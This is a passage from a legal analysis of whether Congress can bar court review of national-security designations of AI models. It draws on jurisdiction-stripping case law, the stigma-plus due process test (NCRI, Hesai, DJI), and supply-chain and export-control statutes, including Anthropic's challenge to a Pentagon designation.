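Most of these examples come from the Constitution itself or from judges' own restraint. They prove that no court can hear some constitutional claims, but not that Congress can add to those claims by statute. The examples also concern the government's own offices and secrets, whereas D is a private business that wants to sell a model the government never had a right to control.

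Sovereign immunity is a better argument, because nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress decides whether to give it. Scalia pointed out that without a statute allowing such suits, no court could order the Treasury to pay for property the government had taken, even though the Constitution requires compensation. In *Al-Zahrani*, a suit by the fathers of two men who died at Guantanamo, the D.C. Circuit took much the same view of damages.

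D wants the designation lifted and is not asking for money. The government has consented to suits of that kind in the APA, but Congress could withdraw that consent for AI designations. Even then, D could sue the Secretary by name. Under *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), a suit against an official who acts unconstitutionally does not count as a suit against the government, because the government cannot authorise such an act.

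Congress could answer that too, using a later Supreme Court decision. In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), companies caring for disabled people in Idaho asked for an order making state officials pay the rates that federal Medicaid law required. Scalia, now writing for a majority, explained that judges created suits to stop officials from breaking the law as part of equity, the body of law behind injunctions. Congress can limit these suits, expressly or by implication, and the majority found that it had done so in Medicaid. Congress could therefore say that its new bar limits only remedies and leaves rights unchanged.

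*Armstrong* helps Congress less than its language suggests. The care providers were trying to enforce a statute, and Congress may choose how people enforce its statutes. The federal health department could also withhold money from Idaho if the state broke the rules. D, by contrast, would be enforcing the Constitution against the same executive that had designated it, and would have nowhere else to seek relief.

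The oldest authority on the other side is *United States v. Klein*, in which the Court refused to let Congress use jurisdiction to defeat a claim by a pardoned cotton owner's estate. D could make the same objection if Congress passed a bar to save designations that judges had just found unconstitutional. But the Court left Congress free to withdraw a whole class of appeals, and a general bar covering every designation, past and future, looks more like such a withdrawal than like an instruction about who should win.

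The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, stated the objection more directly in *Battaglia v. General Motors* (1948). After the Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that employers owed wages for time workers spent walking to their machines and getting ready, unions sued for billions of dollars in back pay. Congress wiped out the claims and barred all federal and state courts from hearing them. The Second Circuit said that Congress could not use its power over jurisdiction to take property without due process or just compensation, so the court first had to decide whether wiping out the claims was constitutional. It found that doing so was constitutional, and only then accepted that courts could not hear the claims. On this approach, a bar on review is valid only if the law it protects is constitutional, so the bar would fail if the designation procedure denied due process.

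The workers lost, so the Second Circuit's warning to Congress did not decide the case. The strongest language on D's side, from *Bartlett v. Bowen* (1987), did not decide that case either. A woman sued over Medicare's refusal to pay for her late sister's care in a Christian Science nursing home, arguing that the rule discriminated on the basis of religion. Her claim was below the $1,000 that the statute required for judicial review. The D.C. Circuit read the statute as still allowing constitutional challenges. That was enough to settle the matter, but Judge Harry Edwards went on to say that a law closing every court to such a claim would violate due process and take from judges an essential part of their job. Judge Robert Bork dissented, relying on sovereign immunity.

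Scholars have tried to supply the theory that these opinions lack. The most influential attempt is Henry Hart's article *The Power of Congress to Limit the Jurisdiction of Federal Courts* (1953), which *Robison* cited. Hart thought that Congress could not make so many exceptions to the Supreme Court's jurisdiction that it destroyed the Court's essential role. If Congress barred a claim from the federal courts, he expected the state courts to hear it, because they too are bound by the Constitution.

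State courts are a weak alternative for a claim against a federal official. The Supreme Court held in the nineteenth century that state judges cannot direct a federal officer to perform his duties or order the federal government to free a prisoner. Few lawyers would expect a state judge to have the power to order a cabinet secretary to lift a national security designation. The government could also move the case to federal court, where Congress's bar on review would apply. If the company has a right to have a judge hear its claim, in practice a federal court would have to hear it.

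Richard Fallon, also of Harvard, and Daniel Meltzer offered an answer in 1991 to Scalia's list of claims that no court can hear. They argued that the Constitution does not promise a remedy for every violation, but does require enough remedies overall to keep the government generally within the law. On this view, claims over a stolen election or unpaid damages can go without a remedy, but Congress cannot remove an entire programme from judicial control. Fallon's *Jurisdiction-Stripping Reconsidered* (2010) also treats Congress's purpose as relevant, so a law meant to let officials ignore constitutional rulings would be more suspect than one meant to save time. His approach fits the cases better than a rule that Congress can always or never bar constitutional claims, but it is vague, because a judge has to decide how much remedy is enough.

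The Supreme Court could have clarified some of this in *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018). David Patchak lived near land in Michigan that the Interior Department had taken into trust for a tribe to build a casino, and he sued, arguing that a 1934 statute did not allow the department to do so. While the case was pending, Congress passed a law requiring federal courts to dismiss any suit about that land. Six justices upheld the law, but for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas and three others thought Congress had validly changed the law by removing jurisdiction. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought Congress had withdrawn the government's consent to be sued. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Kennedy and Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that Congress had picked the winner of a single case.

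So *Patchak* has no majority opinion on where *Klein*'s limit lies. It also does not answer D's question, because Patchak claimed that the government had misread a statute, not that it had violated the Constitution in taking the land. Thomas's opinion assumed that Congress had violated no other part of the Constitution when it removed jurisdiction, which is the point in dispute for D.

No court has clearly settled the question. A trial judge in Washington, D.C., faced with an explicit, total bar on review would probably follow the reasoning of *Bartlett* and hear at least a claim that D had received no notice and no chance to reply. The Supreme Court is harder to predict. The justices have avoided the question for more than a century, and they might avoid it again by finding another route to review or by ruling that D had received enough process and would lose anyway. The Court seems unlikely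 to hold outright that Congress may leave an American company with no forum for a due process claim, though *Armstrong* and *Patchak* make such a holding easier to justify than it was when the Court decided *Webster*.

### Mistakes of law and fact

D's main complaint is that the Secretary is wrong about what its model can do, and Congress has much more freedom to bar that kind of claim. An ordinary claim that an agency misread its statute or misjudged the evidence comes from the APA. Congress can remove it by barring review, or by giving an official so much discretion that a court has no standard to apply, as happened with Doe's APA claims. The clear-statement rule for constitutional claims does not cover ordinary APA claims. D would have only the general presumption that agency action is reviewable, which clear wording defeats.

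In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that courts could not review the facts behind an immigration judge's refusal to grant permanent residence. Congress had barred review of such refusals except for constitutional claims and questions of law. Pankajkumar Patel, who was in the United States without permission, had ticked a box on a Georgia driving-licence form saying that he was a US citizen. He told the immigration judge that it was a mistake, but the judge did not believe him and refused him permanent residence. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that no court could now correct even an obvious factual error in such a case.

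A judge might order the Secretary to hand over a test report but be unable to rule that the report confuses D's model with a competitor's. Lawyers will try to turn factual complaints into constitutional ones, for example by arguing that a finding with no evidence behind it denies due process. That argument may work if the Secretary has no evidence, but it will rarely work if the Secretary has some evidence that D's engineers think is poor.

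### Ultra vires review

One non-constitutional claim, called *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), sometimes survives a review bar. It lets a court stop an official who has acted wholly outside the authority Congress granted, even if the APA does not apply. The standard example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Federal labour law forbade the National Labor Relations Board to put professional and non-professional workers in the same bargaining unit unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board combined them without a vote. The statute gave the professionals no way to appeal at that stage, but the Supreme Court allowed their suit because the Board had broken an express command.

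Endrias and Rozenshtein argued in Anthropic's favor that a clause protecting actions "under" a statute cannot protect actions that the statute never allowed. But almost any legal mistake can be described as an action the statute never allowed, including an agency's misreading of the statute itself. If that were enough to permit review, a review bar would block almost nothing.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the exception very small. The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas, and the state and Fasken, a local landowner, sued. Neither counted as a party to the licensing case, so they could not use the ordinary appeal and turned to ultra vires review instead. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, accepted that such review exists in theory. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory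 Body Can Issue Licenses* reports that he called it a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game, repeating a phrase from his own 2009 opinion.

Justice Kavanaugh limited ultra vires review to violations of a specific prohibition in a statute, so an arguable misreading is not enough. This review is also unavailable if the law gives the challenger another adequate route to court. Texas and Fasken had one, since they could have appealed the Commission's refusal to admit them as parties. They also could not start in a court of appeals, because the Supreme Court found no precedent for bringing such a claim first anywhere but a trial court.

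Kavanaugh also wrote that the exception does not apply where a statutory review scheme forecloses every other kind of review, and the government would say that D's bar does that. The trial judge in *Ralls* took a similar view when she dismissed the ultra vires claim against the President. D could answer that its statute contains no review scheme at all. Kavanaugh took the limit from *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), where a bank holding company could not sue at once but could have appealed later.

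Even if a court accepted that answer, D would need an unusually plain violation. The law lets the Secretary designate frontier models. If the Secretary designated D itself, and so banned everything it sells, or designated D's old spelling checker, D could argue that Congress never granted that power. To fit Kavanaugh's test exactly, D would also need the statute to expressly forbid such a step, and it does not. An ultra vires claim against the designation D actually received would almost certainly fail, because the model is a frontier model and a dispute over how dangerous it is concerns how the Secretary used the power, not whether the power exists.

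## What the government owes a company before labelling it a danger

The review bar in Developer D's case does not mention constitutional claims, so a court could probably hear D's complaint that the Secretary gave it no warning and no chance to reply. D would still have to show that the Constitution entitled it to those things, since the frontier-model law does not. Whether the Constitution does also determines how much harm a review bar can do. If due process requires a hearing, someone must be able to order an unwilling Secretary to hold one, and nobody could if the bar closed every court. If due process requires nothing, D has no procedural right for a court to enforce.

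### When a label triggers due process

The government can damage a company's reputation without owing it a hearing. Under the stigma-plus test, a label triggers due process only if it harms the company's reputation and also changes its legal status or shuts it out of its trade.

The test grew out of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). The police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, had posted notices in every liquor shop in town forbidding anyone to sell or give alcohol to a local woman for a year. State law allowed this for people whose heavy drinking exposed their families to poverty or threatened the peace, and it made serving them a misdemeanor. Nobody had asked for her side. Justice William Douglas's majority opinion emphasized the disgrace of the label and held that she should have had notice and a chance to be heard.

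Five years later, in *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court read that decision narrowly. Police chiefs in and around Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a photograph of Edward Davis, who worked for the local newspapers. The police had arrested him for shoplifting the year before, but no court had decided whether he was guilty, and a judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. His supervisor warned him but did not fire him. Justice William Rehnquist held that Davis had no due process claim because he had lost only his good name, while the woman in Wisconsin had also lost the legal right to buy alcohol. Davis could still sue for defamation in state court. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the police could now brand innocent people as criminals without a trial.

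Rehnquist drew partly on a 1951 case about the Attorney General's list of "Communist" organisations. In that case, Justice Robert Jackson observed that the listed groups found it harder to attract audiences and donations because of public disapproval, not because of the law. By that reasoning, a department that published a warning about an AI model without attaching any legal consequence would probably owe the developer no hearing, even if many customers left.

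The D.C. Circuit recognises two ways for a company to prove the "plus". It can show that the label takes away a legal right, for example by automatically excluding it from some category of government contracts, or that the stigma is so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its line of business. A dairy company succeeded on the second ground because nearly all its work was for the government, and a finding that it "lacked integrity" would probably have come up every time it bid for a contract.

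### The right to reply

The rules on what the government owes a company before labelling it a danger come from cases about terrorism. A 1996 law lets the Secretary of State designate a foreign organisation that engages in terrorism and threatens US security. The government can then freeze its money and keep its members out of the country, and anyone who knowingly gives it material support commits a crime. The original law gave the organisation no notice and no chance to respond. The organisation could appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days, but the judges looked only at the file the Secretary had compiled, which could contain press stories, hearsay and classified reports.

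In 1999 the State Department renewed its designation of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, as a foreign terrorist organization. It extended the designation to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which it considered the same group under another name. Both challenged the decision. In the D.C. Circuit's *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (*NCRI*, 2001), Judge David Sentelle found that the designation complied with the statute but violated due process.

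The government relied on *Paul v. Davis*, arguing that it had done no more than defame the two groups. Sentelle answered that a designated group also loses the right to hold a bank account, and that one of the two claimed to have one, which was enough for due process to apply. He then distinguished what procedure the groups should get from when they should get it, which the government's lawyers had run together. Secrecy affects what procedure they get, because the government need not hand over classified evidence, but it does not explain why the government should wait until after the designation to hand over unclassified evidence.

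The government also pointed out that the Secretary must consult two other cabinet members and notify congressional leaders. Sentelle did not see how telling Congress could replace telling the organisation about to lose its property. He drafted a sample letter in which the Secretary tells a group that a designation is under consideration, summarises the unclassified evidence and invites a response. He could not see how sending it would damage foreign policy, especially when the group was already on the list.

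The court required the Secretary, after tentatively deciding to designate an organisation, to tell it so, show it the unclassified material behind the decision, and let it reply at least in writing. The Secretary need not hold anything like a trial. The Secretary may postpone these steps until after the designation only by showing the court a "particularized need" to do so.

Both groups won, but the court left their designations in place for reasons of national security and sent the case back. After reading the People's Mojahedin's reply, the Secretary designated the group again in September 2001. The group sued again and lost in 2003. The National Council's next challenge failed in 2004.

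The People's Mojahedin did better in 2010. It had asked the Secretary in July 2008 to revoke its designation, arguing that it had renounced violence in 2001, given up its weapons to US forces in 2003 and come off Britain's terrorist list. The Secretary refused in January 2009 and showed the group the unclassified evidence only afterwards, in a heavily redacted 20-page summary. The government disclosed more during the lawsuit, including an allegation that the group's members had planned suicide attacks in Karbala, Iraq. It released some of this material on the day the group's opening brief was due.

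In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the State Department again. The department argued that disclosing the unclassified evidence earlier would have made no difference because the key evidence was classified. The court replied that a convincing answer to the unclassified evidence might have changed the Secretary's view of the classified evidence. The department also complained that the law's 180-day deadline left too little time to declassify documents. The court answered that a statutory deadline cannot override the Constitution. It told the Secretary to identify which sources she believed and which part of the legal definition each one supported.

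The D.C. Circuit left open whether the government may designate someone on evidence that is mostly secret. It had never decided the question because secret evidence had not been essential in any of its earlier cases under the 1996 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later wrote the *Ralls* opinion, thought the court's precedents already allowed such designations. She agreed to send the case back only because she could not tell whether the Secretary had relied on the classified part alone.

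### Hesai

On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit extended these rules to a technology company. Since 2021 Congress has required the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The list had grown to 188 companies, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The statute does not expressly require the Secretary to warn a company before listing it.

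Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that measure a car's surroundings, mainly for driver-assistance systems and self-driving fleets. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, citing extra grounds and evidence that Hesai had not seen. James Tysse, who argued Hesai's appeal, told *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that the listing hurt the company's share price, scared customers and put a planned US manufacturing operation at risk.

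Judge Bradley Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, found that Hesai met both parts of the stigma-plus test. The government did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation. The "plus" came from other statutes, which bar listed companies from Pentagon contracts and from various contracts, grants and loans at the departments of Homeland Security and Energy. The government objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that losing the right to compete was enough. In the Wisconsin case, the Supreme Court had likewise not asked whether the woman planned to buy alcohol.

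The government's main defence was that the list protects national security, so the hearing could wait. Garcia treated *NCRI* as having already rejected that general argument. The Pentagon also argued more specifically that a company with advance notice might move its assets into new firms or hide who owned it. That is a sensible worry about some companies, but the Pentagon had not explained why Hesai, whose shares trade publicly, would do this. Hesai had also been on the list since January, so it had known of the Pentagon's interest for months, and a letter in October would hardly have given it a new reason to hide anything.

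The government also cited *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning its owner. A warning could have led someone to sail the yacht away, but the Pentagon had not shown that a warning letter would similarly defeat a listing.

The last argument, which had persuaded the trial judge, was that the violation was harmless because Hesai never identified the evidence it would have submitted. If courts accepted that, agencies could skip the hearing and then make the company prove it would have won. The D.C. Circuit had refused to presume harmlessness in both terrorism cases and refused again, because an agency's complete failure to follow a required procedure is not harmless if there is any doubt about its effect. Hesai also had no chance to answer the new grounds.

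Even so, the court left the 2024 listing in force while the Pentagon reconsidered. By then the Pentagon had also put Hesai on its June 2026 list, this time publishing its reasons, as a 2024 amendment requires. Tysse called the decision "a permanent constraint on the government going forward". That fairly describes the rule, which binds the Pentagon for every company it lists from now on, but so far it has done little to help Hesai.

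### Why DJI lost the same argument

Four days earlier, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a different D.C. Circuit panel had rejected a due process claim from the Chinese drone maker DJI, in an opinion also written by Garcia. The Pentagon had listed DJI in 2022, 2024 and 2025, each time without notice, and DJI faced the same exclusions from federal contracts as Hesai. But on appeal DJI argued only the second kind of "plus", that the label had broadly shut it out of its business.

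The evidence did not support that claim. DJI had lost some large customers, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones. But it still sold to consumers, companies and governments around the world, and by its own account it was still the market leader. Garcia quoted an estimate that it held 90 per cent of the global consumer market. He declined to say how much business a company must lose to qualify, but found that DJI's losses fell well short. DJI's lawyers had mentioned the ban on Pentagon contracts without basing an argument on it, so the court treated the point as forfeited. DJI would very likely have won its due process claim if it had made the argument that succeeded for Hesai, so its defeat should not be read as narrowing the right.

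DJI did win on another point. The Pentagon assumed that to list DJI, it had to find that the company "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but in the public version everything except the heading was blacked out. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the classified text, using reasons assembled from other parts of the report and from the government's briefs. The D.C. Circuit reversed because a court may uphold an agency only on the reasons the agency itself gave, and the hidden paragraphs might have had nothing to do with the facts that the government's lawyers were now emphasising. The trial judge may now read those paragraphs and decide whether DJI's lawyers can see any of them.

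DJI lost on the evidence it could see. The Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI was receiving Chinese state subsidies, and Garcia thought this reasonable, since a court asks only whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as enough to support the finding.

Neither company has come off the list. 肖 reports that another listed firm, the drug-research contractor WuXi AppTec, won a court order on 7 August that stops the Pentagon from giving effect to its listing while the case continues, so judges sometimes suspend a designation before the case is decided.

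A review bar like D's would probably block DJI's administrative-law claim but not Hesai's constitutional claim. A company subject to such a bar probably could not get a judge to throw out a decision for which the Secretary had given no intelligible reason, unless it could argue that the failure denied it due process, for instance because replying to unexplained evidence is pointless.

### Foreign developers

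The Pentagon did not deny that Hesai and DJI, both Chinese companies, could invoke the Fifth Amendment, but other foreign developers may be unable to. In 1999, in an earlier round of the People's Mojahedin litigation, the D.C. Circuit held that a foreign entity "without property or presence in this country" has no constitutional rights.

A small presence in the United States can be enough to give a foreign group due process rights. In *NCRI* the government admitted that the National Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and a claim to a small bank account. After reading a record that included classified material, the D.C. Circuit found the group's connections to the country substantial, but it declined to set a general threshold. The People's Mojahedin had no real presence of its own, but the government had insisted that the two groups were one, so the court held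 that the National Council's presence counted for both.

A foreign laboratory with a sales office in San Francisco would therefore probably have the same right to notice as Hesai. One that publishes its model for anyone to download, and has no staff, property or customers in the United States, probably would not. A developer abroad that sells access over the internet to thousands of Americans but owns nothing in the country is a harder case, because no decision discussed here settles whether paying customers amount to presence. A laboratory that is part of a foreign government would have a further problem because, as the court noted, governments deal with each other through diplomacy and not under the Due Process Clause.

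### Developer D's claim

D is an American company, so none of this applies to it. The designation also took away a legal right by making it a crime to deploy a model that D could lawfully deploy before. That is a heavier loss than Hesai's exclusion from some federal contracts. D may not need stigma-plus at all, because it has lost the use of something it owns, as Ralls did with its wind farms.

Courts have usually required notice for decisions like the Secretary's, which singled out one company's model based on evidence about that model. The government's best reply is that it labelled a product, not D, and that it regularly regulates dangerous products without holding a hearing for each manufacturer. It can do that when it makes general rules. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the tax valuation of all property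 in Denver without giving every owner a hearing. Similarly, if Congress banned every model above some measured level of capability, D could hardly demand its own hearing on whether the ban was wise.

D's position would be weaker under a milder law. If the law only barred federal agencies from buying the model, the government would say that D could still sell them everything else, and *Hesai* does not decide whether excluding a single product is enough. If the label had no legal consequence, D would have to prove that it had broadly shut D out of its business, which DJI failed to do. A start-up that earns nearly all its money from one model might be able to prove this, but a large software company with one designated model among hundreds of products almost certainly could not.

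If D has a protected interest, the Secretary should have sent it the unclassified test results and waited for a written answer. These steps would help D more than they helped the People's Mojahedin. A political group can seldom disprove an anonymous report that its members planned an attack, but D has the model and can rerun any test it is told the model failed. If D's reply showed that the testers had used the wrong version or counted a harmless answer as dangerous, a conscientious Secretary would find it hard to ignore.

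That assumes the Secretary discloses the test. The results that matter most might describe how a model helps someone make a weapon, and the Secretary could reasonably classify them. D might then receive a letter with the conclusion and little else. The 2010 decision left open whether a designation can rest mainly on evidence that its target never sees. The judges who wrote that opinion clearly doubted that it could, though Henderson did not, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question for designations of this kind.

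### When the government may act first

The government can sometimes act without a prior hearing. In *Palestine Information Office v. Shultz* (1988), the D.C. Circuit let the State Department close a foreign mission in response to alleged terrorism, accepting that a prior hearing would burden foreign policy. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed the government to seize a yacht without one because the yacht could disappear.

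To meet this standard, the Secretary would have to show that the delay, or the warning itself, would cause harm in this case. Danger alone is not enough. Every group on the terrorist list is there because the government considers it a threat to national security, and the court still required notice.

If D had planned to publish the model's files the next morning, the situation would be close to the yacht case. No order can recall the files once thousands of people have copies, and a developer who learned that a ban was coming might publish early. The Secretary would also have a good argument for acting without notice if attackers were already using the model to break into hospital networks and each day of delay meant more victims, even though a warning would not tempt D to do anything worse. On the actual facts, the argument is much weaker. D runs the model on its own computers, switched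 it off on the day it was told to, and gave no sign of wanting to evade the law. Unless the Secretary had evidence that harm was already under way, it is hard to see how a week's notice would have made things worse.

The government could reasonably argue that AI cases move faster than terrorism cases, and that a dangerous ability might be discovered months after release and spread within hours. A short emergency order would handle this better than a final designation. The Secretary could stop deployment at once, send D the evidence the same day, and decide within a couple of weeks whether to make the ban permanent. The pace of AI also makes mistaken designations more harmful to developers. If a developer replaces its flagship model every few months, a mistake that takes half a year to correct can last for the model's entire commercial life.

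Even in a real emergency, the government may only postpone the hearing. In *NCRI*, the D.C. Circuit required the Secretary to justify late notice to a court. It added that when a hearing after the event is enough, a judge's review of the Secretary's own file cannot replace it. D's law requires no hearing at any stage. With the model already off, the Secretary would have little reason to hold one quickly, and if courts upheld the review bar even for constitutional claims, the Secretary would never have to persuade a judge that there had been an emergency.

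## Review clauses in the laws that can be used against AI developers

The law in Developer D's case combines a criminal ban with a clause that bluntly bars court review. Some of the real laws that officials could use against an AI developer send every challenge to a single appeals court, while the export-control statute makes the APA inapplicable without mentioning courts. Section 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers, forbids review "in any Federal court", but only if the secretary has kept information secret. Neither these laws nor the two frontier-model bills described below plainly close every court to every claim, though Section 3252 comes closest.

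### The Pentagon's bar in section 3252

Section 3252 arose from concern about foreign suppliers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced it to a Senate committee's fear in 2010 that the globalisation of the computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

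The section is in the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces. Subsection (a)(1) lets the secretary keep a supplier out of a contract or subcontract for a national security system, a step called a "covered procurement action". Subsection (a)(2) lets the secretary limit disclosure of the reasons for doing so.

The review bar, in subsection (c) under the heading "Limitation on disclosure", applies only if the secretary has used the power in (a)(2). In that case "no action undertaken by the agency head under such authority" can be challenged "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a complaint that an agency broke the rules in awarding a contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, and a specialised federal court both hear many of them.

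Subsection (c) bars court review of a secretary's decision to exclude a supplier only if the secretary withholds information about the reasons. To do so, the secretary must find in writing that disclosing the information is more dangerous than withholding it. But the secretary may withhold information "in whole or in part", so redacting one page might be enough to prevent review. A secretary who expects to lose in court therefore has a reason to withhold something.

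Endrias and Rozenshtein doubted that the Pentagon could meet this condition in Anthropic's case, because Hegseth had announced his reasons on social media. That is a fair point about his reasons, but a secretary could publish a political explanation and still withhold an intelligence report. The government eventually filed its entire record on the California court's public docket, which left little for the bar to protect.

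The text does not settle whether a secretary could disclose everything, get sued, and then withhold a new document to end the case. The bar applies once the secretary "has exercised" the power, and nothing in the section ties that to the date of the lawsuit. Still, a court always has power to decide whether it has jurisdiction, so a judge could at least check that the secretary had made the written determination.

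On the narrow reading of "such authority", the bar on review protects only the decision to withhold information. The power to withhold is the only authority that subsection (c) mentions before that phrase. Elsewhere the section numbers the power to withhold and the power to exclude separately. The next paragraph of subsection (c) uses the phrase "covered procurement action" when it means an exclusion, so the drafters could have named exclusions in the bar but did not. A judge who adopted this reading could not make the Pentagon release its file, but could decide whether the exclusion was lawful.

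On the broad reading, the bar on review also covers the exclusion. Companies file bid protests because they lost a contract, and hardly any would file one just to complain about secrecy, so the mention of bid protests makes more sense if Congress had exclusions in mind. The power to withhold information would also be less useful if a hostile supplier could sue over its exclusion and make the government defend its reasons. But judges can read secret evidence privately, and Congress has provided for that in the parallel civilian statute.

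Endrias and Rozenshtein raised the narrow reading but did not depend on it. The narrow reading fits the statute's wording better, while the broad reading gives the bar more effect. Since courts presume that agency action is reviewable unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, a judge would probably choose the narrow reading.

The reference to bid protests is ambiguous too. It could forbid both protests at the Government Accountability Office and lawsuits of any kind in federal court, or it could forbid only bid protests, in either place. Under the second reading, a company could still bring an ordinary APA suit against its designation. Section 1327 of Title 41, which Congress wrote in 2018, offers some support for that reading. It forbids "administrative review or judicial review" and gives "bid protests before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court" as an example.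 There the words plainly describe protests in both places, and Congress added a broader phrase to cover other kinds of review. But a later statute is only modest evidence of what an earlier Congress meant.

The government's best argument that the bar covers constitutional claims is that "no action" and "any Federal court" make no exceptions. But the bar never mentions the Constitution, and under the clear-statement rule a court would very likely hold that constitutional claims survive. Equally broad wording failed to stop Ralls, the company with the Oregon wind farms. On the narrow reading, the bar would not cover a claim that the exclusion itself was retaliation, so it could matter only for a claim that the secrecy denied the company due process.

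The government used subsection (c) differently in California. It argued that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by following the statute, because Congress had allowed the Pentagon to limit disclosure. That argument is wrong because a statute cannot lower what the Constitution requires.

The bar has two further gaps. It covers actions by "the agency head" but does not mention what other officials or departments do to carry out the designation. It also does not mention state courts, though they could offer little help against a federal official.

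### One court for civilian and military supply chain orders

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers much the same danger as section 3252, with more procedure. Under section 4713 of the U.S. Code's title on public contracts, the head of any executive agency, including the Pentagon, can exclude a supplier of information technology. That term includes software and cloud services, so it easily covers a frontier model sold over the internet. Section 4713 concerns what "any person" might do to a system, rather than what an "adversary" might do, as in section 3252, so an American developer would find it harder to argue that it falls outside the wording.

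The agency must first obtain a joint recommendation from its senior purchasing and technology officials. It must then notify the supplier, disclose as much of the basis for exclusion as national security allows, and give the supplier 30 days to reply. The head of the agency must consider the reply before deciding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency may exclude the supplier first, but it must then send the notice and consider the reply as soon as practicable.

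The same Act lets an interagency council recommend exclusion or removal orders that reach further. Endrias and Rozenshtein explain that a government-wide order would require the defence secretary, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence each to act. As of March 2026, they knew of one public use of either supply chain statute before Anthropic's case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. That order applied only to intelligence agencies' contracts.

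Section 1327 of the U.S. Code bars judicial review of these exclusions, and of anything an agency does to implement them, with one exception. The supplier may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of being notified. That court applies much the same tests as in an APA case, including whether the action is "contrary to constitutional right, power, privilege, or immunity". Only the Supreme Court may review its ruling, no other court can hear the claim, and the supplier has no other judicial remedy.

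This is channelling, in which Congress sends all challenges to one named court, often with a short deadline and a closed record. It avoids the problem of a total bar because a judge can consider every kind of claim, including constitutional ones. But a company loses a lot by starting in an appeals court.

The reviewing court has no trial judge to hear witnesses and no obvious way to question officials under oath. The record consists of the information that the official "relied upon" for the decision. The judges read the classified part alone and then return it to the government. The company sees only the unclassified part, even if the judges cite the classified part.

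In *Bismullah*, a Guantanamo case about a similar limit, the D.C. Circuit refused to review detentions on only the evidence that the recorder had selected. Section 1327 appears to settle the same dispute in the government's favour, since a test result that the official ignored is not something the official relied on. Suppose an agency excluded Developer D's model after one alarming test and ignored three reassuring ones. D might never learn of them. D's reply is a partial safeguard, because the official must consider it and the court could find it arbitrary to ignore strong evidence in it.

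Limiting review to the agency's record would trouble a habeas court, but that limit alone does not make section 1327 unconstitutional. *Boumediene* required that courts be able to consider new evidence because the prisoners were in custody after a weak first hearing. Ordinary APA review is also limited to the agency's record, and section 4713 lets a company add to that record before the agency acts. The limit is most vulnerable in urgent cases, when the agency acts before the company has replied.

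The wording may also leave a gap. The opening bar covers any "action" under section 4713, but the exception covers only a "covered procurement action", a defined term for steps that an agency takes in a particular kind of purchase. If an agency announced that a developer was a risk but had not yet excluded it from any purchase, the government could argue that the bar applied and the exception did not. If a court agreed, the developer would have only the arguments against a total bar. Jurisdiction was in enough doubt that on 8 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address it in their briefs on Anthropic's petition. The court later ruled on the merits.

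The deadline can also begin before the company knows the full reasons. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) records that the company received a notice on 4 March and the written determination on 19 March. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, reports that it sued on 9 March, before the determination arrived, filing a petition in the D.C. Circuit and a complaint in California. It needed two filings because the Pentagon had used sections 3252 and 4713, and only section 4713 has a channelling clause. A challenge to section 3252 starts before an ordinary trial judge, so one dispute produced two cases with different judges, records and rules.

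### Export controls without the APA

Export controls can affect AI developers in two ways. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which generally bars the company from receiving American exports, as it did with the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in January 2025. It can also restrict exports of a product, including one that an American company makes. A rule the department issued the same month would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models. In May, before developers had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

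With two exceptions, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts "the functions exercised" under it from a list of APA provisions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*), including the rules on public comment and all the provisions on judicial review. A company cannot bring the usual APA lawsuit. But the Act does not forbid courts to do anything, and it leaves open whether a company may bring another kind of suit.

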